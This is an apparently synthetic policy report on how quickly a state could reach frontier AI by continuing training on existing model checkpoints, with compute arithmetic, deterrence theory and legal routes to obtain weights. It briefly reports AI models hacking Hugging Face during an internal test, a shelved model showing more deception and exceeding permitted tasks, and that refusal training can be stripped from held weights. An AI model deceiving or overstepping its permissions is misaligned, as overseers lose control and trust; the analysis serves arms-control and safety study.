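# Continued Training of Existing Commercial AI Models as a Shortcut to Frontier Capability

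## What a checkpoint is and what breakout time means

A state that wants an AI system as capable as the strongest in existence can train one from scratch or continue training a model that one of its own companies has already trained. Continuing is faster because the existing model is a file that stores the results of its earlier training. How much faster matters to any government that has to judge how quickly a rival could move. For example, a party to an agreement that limits AI development would want to know how much notice it would get if the other side broke the terms. Analysts often estimate this by counting compute, the amount of arithmetic that training takes. But much of the arithmetic for an existing model has already been done, and it is far from obvious how to count it.

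### From random numbers to a working model

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the weights, so no engineer writes them by hand. Large models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

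A model with 10 billion weights is small by current standards. Its weights start out random, so its predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the developer feeds in a very large body of text, perhaps a trillion tokens from websites, books and computer code. At each position the model predicts the next token. The training software measures the error, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced it, and adjusts all 10 billion weights at once. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text. After a few hundred thousand such steps, the weights encode grammar, many facts and a fair amount of skill at tasks like arithmetic and programming. The result is a base model, which continues a text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

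Continued pretraining follows the same procedure as pretraining but starts from an existing model's weights instead of random ones. The data are usually new, such as more mathematics, more recent text, another language or longer documents. Training can still change every weight, but developers have to choose the step size carefully because large steps can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

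Fine-tuning uses a far smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants, such as a question with a good answer or a request with a suitable refusal. People write or check many of these examples. The weights usually change only a little, and sometimes the developer freezes them and trains a small set of extra weights instead. Fine-tuning on this scale tends to change how the model responds more than what it knows.

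In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. If the task is a programming problem, the grader can run the code against tests. The software then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Because the model produces its own training material instead of copying example answers, much of the computing goes into running it (inference) before any weights change.

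Fine-tuning and RL together make up post-training. Their order isn't fixed, and a company can return to last year's base model and post-train it afresh, or add another round of RL to a model it has already released. A government with access to the company's files could do the same.

### What the file holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training, from which training can resume. Developers save checkpoints routinely so that they don't have to start over when chips fail during a long run. They also keep copies from the end of each training stage, so a company that has released one model probably has a series of checkpoints for it.

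At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 20 gigabytes for the 10-billion-weight model and two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Even the larger file fits on a portable drive. To run a model, a user also needs a description of its architecture (how the weights fit together) and its tokeniser, the table that turns text into tokens. Both take up far less space than the weights.

A checkpoint for resuming training holds more than the model's weights. With the most common training methods, it also includes, for each weight, running averages of recent corrections and a more precise copy of the weight. It records the step number, the current step size and the position in the training data. These additions make the file six or seven times as large as one with only the weights. A country that has only the weights can still train the model further, but the software must rebuild the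 averages, and engineers usually start with small steps while it does so.

A checkpoint doesn't contain the training data, the tasks and graders for RL, or the engineers' knowledge of what went wrong last time, all of which matter in practice. A state gets these along with the weights if it compels or persuades a company to cooperate, but not if it only downloads a published model. Published models also tend to have already gone through post-training, while the company keeps the earlier checkpoints, which may be better starting points.

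### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP. For the model above, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network (a mixture of experts), and for those the rule counts only the parameters that each token uses.

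The rule works just as well for continued pretraining if only the new tokens are counted. It works badly for RL, because the model generates many attempts for each update, and each attempt uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token before any learning takes place. Developers can instead calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of existing models, uses this method, which comes from guidelines to the EU's AI Act. For the first RL stage of the larger Thomson model, its figures correspond to 208 Nvidia B200 chips running for 230,400 seconds (64 hours) at a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.35. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. The second stage used 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, with 224 chips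 running for a little under six days at a utilisation of 0.56.

Neither figure includes the compute used to produce the weights that RL started from. That is the correct way to account for a training stage, but it makes the figures misleading as a measure of how capable the resulting model could be.

### Deterrence and the need for warning

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states restrain one another in AI somewhat as nuclear powers do. Under this arrangement, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states tolerate one another's civilian AI but threaten to disable any project that could give one state decisive power over the others. They would use cyberattacks or other sabotage if that were enough, and strike the data centres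 if it weren't. A government that believes the threat has little reason to start such a project, since it expects the project to be disabled before completion.

*Against racing to AGI*, a July 2025 reply, treats deterrence as a promising strategy but doubts that it could stop AI development for good, and expects it to slow development instead. The paper also warns of military escalation: if developers protect their projects well enough against cyberattack and sabotage, rivals can threaten them only with ballistic attack, which makes a crisis much more dangerous.

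The threat also requires that the rival find out in time. Once training has finished, the state can copy the weights to a dozen places, and destroying the data centre that produced them no longer removes the model (though it may still cost the state chips that it needs to run it). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the requirement into an economic model of two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. One of them, the follower, starts six months behind and secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if

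detection delay + response delay < catch-up time

or if the pause was due to end before the follower could catch up anyway. Catch-up time here means the time the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Detection is itself more than one task. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and both from having countermeasures ready in time.

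In Gan's example, catch-up takes 12 months at the start of the pause. After a year in which both sides comply, it takes 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing while the capability gap stays the same. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating, followed by an instant response, would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. Gan offers these numbers as illustrations, with inputs taken partly from a published scenario, so they are not estimates of how many months any real country would need.

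More basically, the model assumes that being overtaken matters. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the halted leader. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months and then restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, militarily or otherwise. Deterrence of AI projects assumes that a temporary lead is useful in this way.

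### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, the interval that such warning has to fit into is called breakout time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains "breakout" as producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The time this takes depends on a country's capacity to enrich uranium and its stock of partly enriched uranium. The 2015 agreement with Iran restricted both so that, for at least ten years, breakout from Iran's declared facilities would take at least a year. The measure appeals to policymakers because it expresses the time they have to intervene as a single number.

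Breakout time measures only how long it would take to produce the uranium for a bomb. The Arms Control Association, in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), says people often mistake it for the time needed to build the bomb, and mentions a leaked Israeli assessment that put the uranium at six months and the bomb at about two years. Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. Iran's fell from about 12 months to between three and six in the year or so before June 2020, while the US State Department found no decision to build a weapon. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government thought covert ones more likely, according to the Congressional Research Service.

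For AI, breakout time is the time a state needs, after deciding to break a limit, to reach the capability that the limit is meant to prevent. The time left for a response is the breakout time minus however long detection takes. The end point is harder to fix than in the nuclear case, where analysts can use the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard quantity of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. AI has no such standard, so an analyst must choose a capability and a way to test for it before estimating breakout time.

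If the estimate is wrong, so is the calculation of how much monitoring an agreement needs. In Gan's model, inspectors who would make *m* findings a month on average catch a cheating country within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the window is half as long, the inspectors must make findings at twice the rate to have the same chance. With the payoffs that Gan assumes, a 12-month window needs about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 percent chance of catching the country in time and is just enough to deter cheating. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind those payoffs, and a government might well want better odds than 32 percent. If the window is really six months, the same inspectors have a chance of about 17 percent, which is too low to deter cheating.

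### Work that is already done

Compute is an obvious basis for estimating breakout time. An article in War on the Rocks calls monitoring the computing resources used for training the most straightforward verifiable limit on advanced AI, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could oblige operators to hand over logs. Draft agreements such as the one by Scher and colleagues set their limits on training in FLOP. To estimate breakout time in months, divide the FLOP that the target capability requires by the FLOP that the state's chips can deliver in a month.

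The numerator is hard to estimate. An analyst who enters the compute needed to train a model from scratch will overstate the breakout time for a state whose companies hold good checkpoints. Subtracting all the compute those companies have already used could understate it, because this counts every FLOP used on last year's model as a full FLOP towards this year's target. The old model may be too small, or further training may add little to it. The remaining compute depends on how models respond to more training, which an analyst can't determine from an inventory of chips.

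If most of the work is already stored in company checkpoints, a count of future training compute misses that work. Suppose a company finished pretraining a strong model last spring, and this autumn the government takes a copy and has engineers add RL. An inspector who counts compute from the day of the takeover records only a small training run, even though the resulting model also relies on all the pretraining the company had already done.

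## Choosing the target and listing the models a state could start from

How much further training a government needs depends on how capable the new system has to be and which existing model the government can get. A short round of RL on last spring's model may be enough, or it may leave the government far from its goal. An analyst has to settle the target and the starting model before estimating the training compute.

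### Three targets

For a state whose companies are behind the frontier, the nearest target is the current frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scores 159.4. A government that started from K2.6 that week would have had to gain about eight points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The target also needs a date, because the frontier advances while the state is training its model.

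A more ambitious government might want to move modestly past the frontier. If its companies already lead, this could mean little more than the next round of training they had planned, whereas a country that is behind has to catch up first.

The most distant target is a qualitatively more capable system, such as one that can do AI research with little human direction and so speed up work on its successors. Agreements to limit AI are mostly meant to prevent such systems.

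The more compute a target requires, the smaller the share an existing checkpoint can supply. Suppose a company used one unit of compute to train its model, and reaching the three targets from scratch would take 1.25, 2 and 10 units. If every FLOP in the old model counted in full, the checkpoint would supply 80 percent of the first total, 50 percent of the second and 10 percent of the third. These multiples are invented, but successive generations of models do tend to use more hardware. InfoQ (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, saying that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would come online next. Huang sells the chips and didn't say how many of them would train any one model. Still, if a new model takes several times the compute of the last one, the old checkpoint can supply only a small part of it.

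Matching the frontier is also easier because another developer has already shown that it can be done. The state can test its model on the same benchmarks and, if the developer sells access to the leading model, collect that model's answers as training material. The third target has no such model to copy. Nobody can be sure that more training of the current kind will reach it. It may require a larger network or a different design, in which case engineers can't simply load the old weights and continue training.

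But an old model can help without being the starting point. Engineers could use it to write training software, invent practice problems and grade attempts, even if the new model starts from random weights. For the third target, this might save more time than starting from the checkpoint would, and an analyst who only subtracts the FLOP already spent on the checkpoint would miss that saving.

### Open-weight models

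Any state can download a model whose developer has published the weights, so the best open-weight model is the minimum starting point for every state with the chips to train it further.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the world's best model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, since the open model only has to outscore the older leader in 5 percent of resampled datasets. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months, which is the better figure for judging when a starting model has matched the older leader. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

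Even six months may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a range of four to eight months, based on external data, in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

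Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight lag roughly measures China's lag too. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model previewed on the same day as K2.6, scores 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. These scores give no sign that the closed models Chinese companies had on sale were much better than their open-weight ones, but they don't cover unreleased models.

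More direct measurements exist for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of February on 70 short tasks. AISI also ran a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the test, performed worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

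AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. The second explanation would matter a lot for the third target, since research is also a long task. However, AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. It also says the results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

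Later assessments suggest the gap hasn't closed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. The tests differ, so these results don't form a trend.

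In commercial programming the gap looks smaller. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue. An analyst should estimate the lag from the tests closest to the target. That lag is the interval between product releases by companies working at their normal pace, so it doesn't show how long a state would need to catch up. A government could move faster by concentrating its country's chips on one project, or more slowly if it lost months organising it.

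Training compute is a poor way to rank the candidates. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 took perhaps eleven times as much compute but scores less than two points higher.

### Closed models, released and unreleased

When a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights, outsiders can test the model, though they may not see everything it can do. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it restricted the model's strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers. It also took care to teach the model to stay within what the user intended, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A government that had the weights could soon get past such restrictions. AISI says that the training developers use to make a model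 refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

Unreleased models are harder to list. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had already run internal evaluations of Astra, so the company had a working version at least four weeks before customers did. In July, according to MacRumors (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model" that wasn't Astra had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Anyone who listed OpenAI's models from its product page that month would have missed at least one stronger model, which the public learned about because it took part in the hack.

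OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September and may never release it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI plans to keep the "base architecture" and run more RL on it for future GPT-6 models. This wording is imprecise and second-hand, but OpenAI is presumably keeping the base model, because RL needs trained weights and not just a design.

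If so, OpenAI has a base model that it considers worth more training, and no outsider can test it. The company cited problems with honesty and obedience, not ability, when it shelved the release. A government with lower standards, or one that planned to redo the post-training anyway, might prefer this base model to anything on sale. How much better it is than Astra's base model is unknown. OpenAI confirmed that the shelved model exists, but a company that had never announced a release date could shelve a model without outsiders knowing.

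### From a file of weights to a working project

The weights of such a model would be valuable on their own, but a government that took over the whole project could start sooner and have more choices.

| Part of the handover | What it allows | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | Engineers can return to the base model and redo the post-training | They start from the released version and have to work against its habits |
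| Optimiser state (the running averages saved for each weight) | Training resumes where it stopped | The software rebuilds the averages, with small steps at first |
| Pretraining data | Engineers can mix old text with new, so that the model forgets less | They have to assemble a substitute |
| Training code and settings | The model runs efficiently on thousands of chips from the start | Engineers rewrite and debug the software |
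| RL environments (tasks, tools and graders) | RL can continue at once | Engineers have to build the tasks before the model can practise |

The optimiser state is probably the easiest to do without. Earlier checkpoints are harder to replace. In a typical pretraining run, engineers lower the learning rate towards the end, which improves the model but makes it harder to train on new material. A checkpoint from before that point can learn from a large body of new text with less disruption. RL also makes a model try fewer kinds of solution, so a government that wants to train it on quite different tasks may do better to go back to the base model.

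RL environments could cause the longest delay. If a grader accepts wrong answers, the model learns to give them, so engineers have to check thousands of tasks before using them at scale. A state with the weights and plenty of chips but no environments could spend weeks or months on this work, very little of which would appear in a count of FLOP. The company's engineers could shorten the delay if they were willing to help.

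### Why companies' models can't simply be merged

A government with access to several companies' models can't combine the best one at programming with the best one at mathematics by adding up their weights. One model may have 60 layers and another 90, with weight matrices of different sizes and different tokenisers, in which case the weights in the first have no counterparts in the second.

Even in models of identical shape, the same unit can respond to different things if the models started from different random numbers. Unit 12 might respond to French text and unit 40 to computer code in one model, and the reverse in the other. Both models work because each one's later layers were trained on its own arrangement. If engineers average the two, each unit responds weakly to both French and code, and the later layers can no longer tell French from code. Averaging often works for models fine-tuned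 from the same base, because most of their units still respond to the same things. It could combine two branches of one company's work, but not models that two companies pretrained separately.

The usual solution is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Engineers give the teacher a large set of problems, save its answers, discard the bad ones, and train the student to predict the rest token by token. They can use several teachers, each for the subject it handles best. If the government has a teacher's weights, it can also record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone. This works best if the teacher and student share a tokeniser.

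Training a student model on a teacher's outputs can take modest compute. Suppose a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token generates ten billion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a student that uses 50 billion parameters per token on that output, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, takes another 3 × 10²¹. The total, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, is about an eighth of the compute used in the first RL stage of the larger Thomson model. Rejected answers and repeated attempts would add to it.

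The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, though, and it may be too small to reproduce some of the teacher's skills. The Decoder's headline on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so far behind in hacking. This may be because companies block hacking requests, which leaves an imitator with few good examples to learn from, however many ordinary programming answers it collects. A state that held the teacher's weights could remove the refusals before distilling, so the lag of today's open-weight models doesn't show how well distillation would work inside a government project.

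### How a government could get the weights

The United States has the strongest closed models within its borders, China can draw on its own companies' models, and most other states have only open-weight models. A company might also hand over its weights willingly, for a contract or out of patriotism, in which case legal limits on what the state can compel hardly matter.

If an American company refused, the government would probably look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the government demand information. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI relied on the act to make developers report large training runs, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked that order in January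 2025.

Forcing a developer to hand over its weights would be much harder than requiring it to report on them. The original act contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The regulations for priority contracts allow a company to turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a developer that has only sold access to its model could argue that the weights are such an item. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation if the government takes private property, and there is no agreed way to price a frontier model. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, so an analyst should check that they are in force. In at least one recent case, legal pressure has sought to restrict a developer's models rather than obtain them. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, has asked a court to stop it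 from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

China's laws are broader as written. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the authorities requisition civilian resources after the state orders a mobilisation. Neither law mentions model weights, but the government may not need to cite them, because companies need its permission to offer chatbots to the public.

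For breakout time, the speed and secrecy of the transfer matter more than whether it would survive in court. An American company that challenged an order in court could delay the project by weeks and alert the rival state. A Chinese company would have less chance to do either. In both countries, a willing company could copy the weights in a day, unless an agreement had placed them in someone else's custody.

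## Calculating the compute that an existing model saves

Suppose a government takes over a company's base model and expects RL alone to bring it up to the target. The government doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, which took P FLOP, but it still has to do the further training, which will take Q. A project that started from random weights and followed the same recipe would have to do both. The existing model therefore saves

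share of final-run compute saved = P / (P + Q)

Final-run compute is the compute of the training that produces the finished model, without experiments and failed runs.

| Further training Q, as a share of P | Compute saved | Training needed from scratch, compared with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 21 times as much |
| 20% | 83% | 6 times as much |
| 100% | 50% | Twice as much |
| 300% | 25% | A third more |

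The amount saved is P in every row, but the percentage falls because the target needs more and more RL, which the base model doesn't contain. Starting from a base model saved nearly all the compute when RL was a brief final stage, but it saves only half if RL takes as much compute as pretraining.

The percentages can also mislead, because a state that saves 83 percent has four times as much training left to do as one that saves 95 percent. Breakout time depends more on Q than on the percentage saved.

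The formula needs adjusting if the state starts from a finished model instead of a base model. Say P is 100 units of compute, the target needs another 100 units of RL, and the company has already done 60 of those. If the state can build on that RL, the existing model supplies 160 of the 200 units, or 80 percent. If the state has to go back to the base model because the earlier RL instilled the wrong habits, the existing model supplies only 100 units, or 50 percent.

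P should also be the compute needed to repeat the pretraining today, which may be less than the company used. Moonshot, for example, came close to GPT-5's score with perhaps an eleventh of the compute, so a state that held GPT-5's weights but could train as efficiently as Moonshot would save closer to the amount Moonshot used.

### DeepSeek's figures

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its models to fill in the formula. It made R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, by adding RL and some fine-tuning to the base model of V3, which it had released a month earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. The base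 model that R1 started from had therefore taken 2.783 million GPU-hours.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the further training took 147,000 hours. DeepSeek used 101,000 of those hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with RL alone. Creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000 hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. Q is therefore 5.3 percent of P, and the base model saved 95 percent of the chip time. A state that could get good worked examples elsewhere, perhaps from a published reasoning model, might not need its own R1-Zero, in which case Q would be under 2 percent of P.

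Both totals are incomplete. V3's excludes earlier research and test runs, and R1's excludes trials on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. V3's post-training also copied reasoning from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours counted for post-training can't include that model's own training, so the two models' accounts aren't fully separate.

R1's further training is harder to estimate in FLOP. For V3's pretraining, the rule from the first section gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that R1-Zero's RL took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of that. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many attempts the model made, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 problems with 64 attempts each at every step. It called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

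The assumption was far too high. DeepSeek has since said that it used 32 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem over 10,400 steps, which makes 5.3 million attempts, about a hundredth of the number in Epoch AI's estimate. The chip time also rules out the old figure, since an H800 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and could produce at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 hours.

A corrected estimate can keep the rest of Epoch AI's method, which counts 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token that the model generates and then learns from. R1-Zero's RL took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if the attempts averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, or 1.6 × 10²² FLOP if they averaged 10,000. Both figures are half a percent or less of V3's pretraining compute.

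R1-Zero's RL is therefore under 1 percent of pretraining in FLOP but 3.6 percent in chip-hours, because chips achieve much less of their peak speed in RL. Some analysts may still be using the old 20 percent figure. Chip-hours are the better unit for breakout time, since a state has a certain number of chips and needs to know how long they will be busy. P and Q have to be in the same unit.

### How large the further training has become

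DeepSeek's next well-documented case is V3.2, from December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that developers of open models spend too little compute on post-training, and reports that V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10 percent of its pretraining compute. That is about twice R1's share, and it reduces the saving to at most 91 percent.

V3.2 also needed continued pretraining of a V3.1-Terminus checkpoint on another 946 billion tokens, equal to 6.4 percent of the tokens in V3's original pretraining. If the 10 percent also refers to that original run, Q was at least 16 percent of P and the saving at most 86 percent. However, the extra pretraining was meant to adapt the model to an attention mechanism that takes less compute because it uses a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. DeepSeek found that an experimental version performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus. The state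 would have to spend compute on a step like this if it wanted long answers in RL to take less compute, but it shouldn't expect the step itself to make the model more capable.

DeepSeek's post-training method also makes Q harder to define. The company used RL to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, all from the same base, and then used the specialists to generate training examples for the final model, V3.2. V3.2 contains none of the specialists' weights, but a state that copied the method would have to train them, so their compute belongs in Q.

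Q's share can be low because the base model is large rather than because there was little RL. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had 140,000 H100-hours of RL, close to R1's total for all its further training. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, this was less than 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia also fine-tuned the model on answers from R1 before the RL began, so it reused DeepSeek's RL as well as Meta's pretraining, but the formula counts only the pretraining.

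The highest share comes from xAI. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute it had used before. Taken literally, this means Q equals P and the saving is 50 percent. But xAI was advertising a product, and "scale" could mean the number of chips in use rather than the total FLOP. R&D World reports that co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed at the launch that the cluster made possible ten times the RL compute of any rival model. Rivals don't publish their RL compute, so Ba was presumably guessing. Grok 4 justifies including a 50 percent case in an estimate, but it doesn't establish that 50 percent is typical.

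It is clearer that the compute used for reasoning training is rising than how much is used. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, its first full reasoning model, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. In 2025, it expected that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing at this pace, it would match that of the largest training runs perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

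Figures from 2026 are consistent with that direction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose current text covers 2026, a single experimental RL run can now take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. The upper figure is about as much as R1-Zero's entire training. The two RL stages of the larger Thomson model used about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times the corrected estimate for R1-Zero, although the Thomson figure is calculated from hardware and utilisation rather than a token count. These are absolute amounts from research and smaller projects, so they don't give the ratio of Q to P at a leading company.

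R1's 5 percent is not a safe assumption for a frontier model in late 2026. A cautious analyst could calculate the estimate with Q at 20 percent and at 100 percent of P, then narrow the range if the company discloses more. The estimate does not establish whether that much RL would reach the target.

### Experiments the state doesn't have to repeat

So far the calculation has covered only final runs. Before a final run, a company tests data mixtures and network designs at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Anyone who starts from the finished checkpoint benefits from this work. DeepSeek, for instance, had tried V3's main design features in V2, so a state that takes V3's weights doesn't need to test those features again.

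*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of this other work three companies do. The figure for OpenAI comes from earlier work by Epoch AI. The other two estimates, for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, became possible when both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their compute spending.

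| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals, whereas the $5 billion for OpenAI is Epoch AI's estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how much went on final runs. They matched each spending period to the models the company released over a period starting one quarter later, and took most of those models' training FLOP from Epoch AI's database. They then calculated the chip-hours needed for that training and multiplied them by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed that chips achieved 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining. For RL, the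 main text gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges.

The error ranges are wide. The largest uncertainty for MiniMax is one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12 percent figure is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but couldn't remove its experiments from the total. Z.ai's total covers mainly fees to outside compute providers and leaves out spending on its own hardware. If that spending was substantial, Z.ai's true share is lower than 12.3 percent.

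The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, while engineers debug or wait for the next job, so experiments that account for 90 percent of the spending could account for well under 90 percent of the arithmetic. Some of the spending outside the final run also went to research for later models or to ideas that failed, and did not help produce a given checkpoint.

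It is tempting to conclude that a checkpoint saves ten times as much compute as its pretraining took. This can be true of the amount without changing the share at all. Write E for the experiments behind the pretraining and F for those that the further training will need:

share of R&D compute saved = (P + E) / (P + E + Q + F)

If RL needs as much compute as pretraining, P and Q can both be set to 1. If the company used 9 units on pretraining experiments and the state needs none for the RL, the share saved is 10/11, or 91 percent. If the RL also needs 9 units of experiments, the share is 10/20, or 50 percent, the same as the simple formula gave. The correction raises the share only if the further training needs fewer experiments per unit of compute than the pretraining did.

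A government that gets the company's RL environments and its engineers' records along with the weights could save close to 91 percent of the compute. One that downloads an open-weight model and works out its own RL methods would save closer to 50 percent, and possibly less. A single experimental run can take up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and ten runs of that size would use about seven times as many GPU-hours as all of R1's further training.

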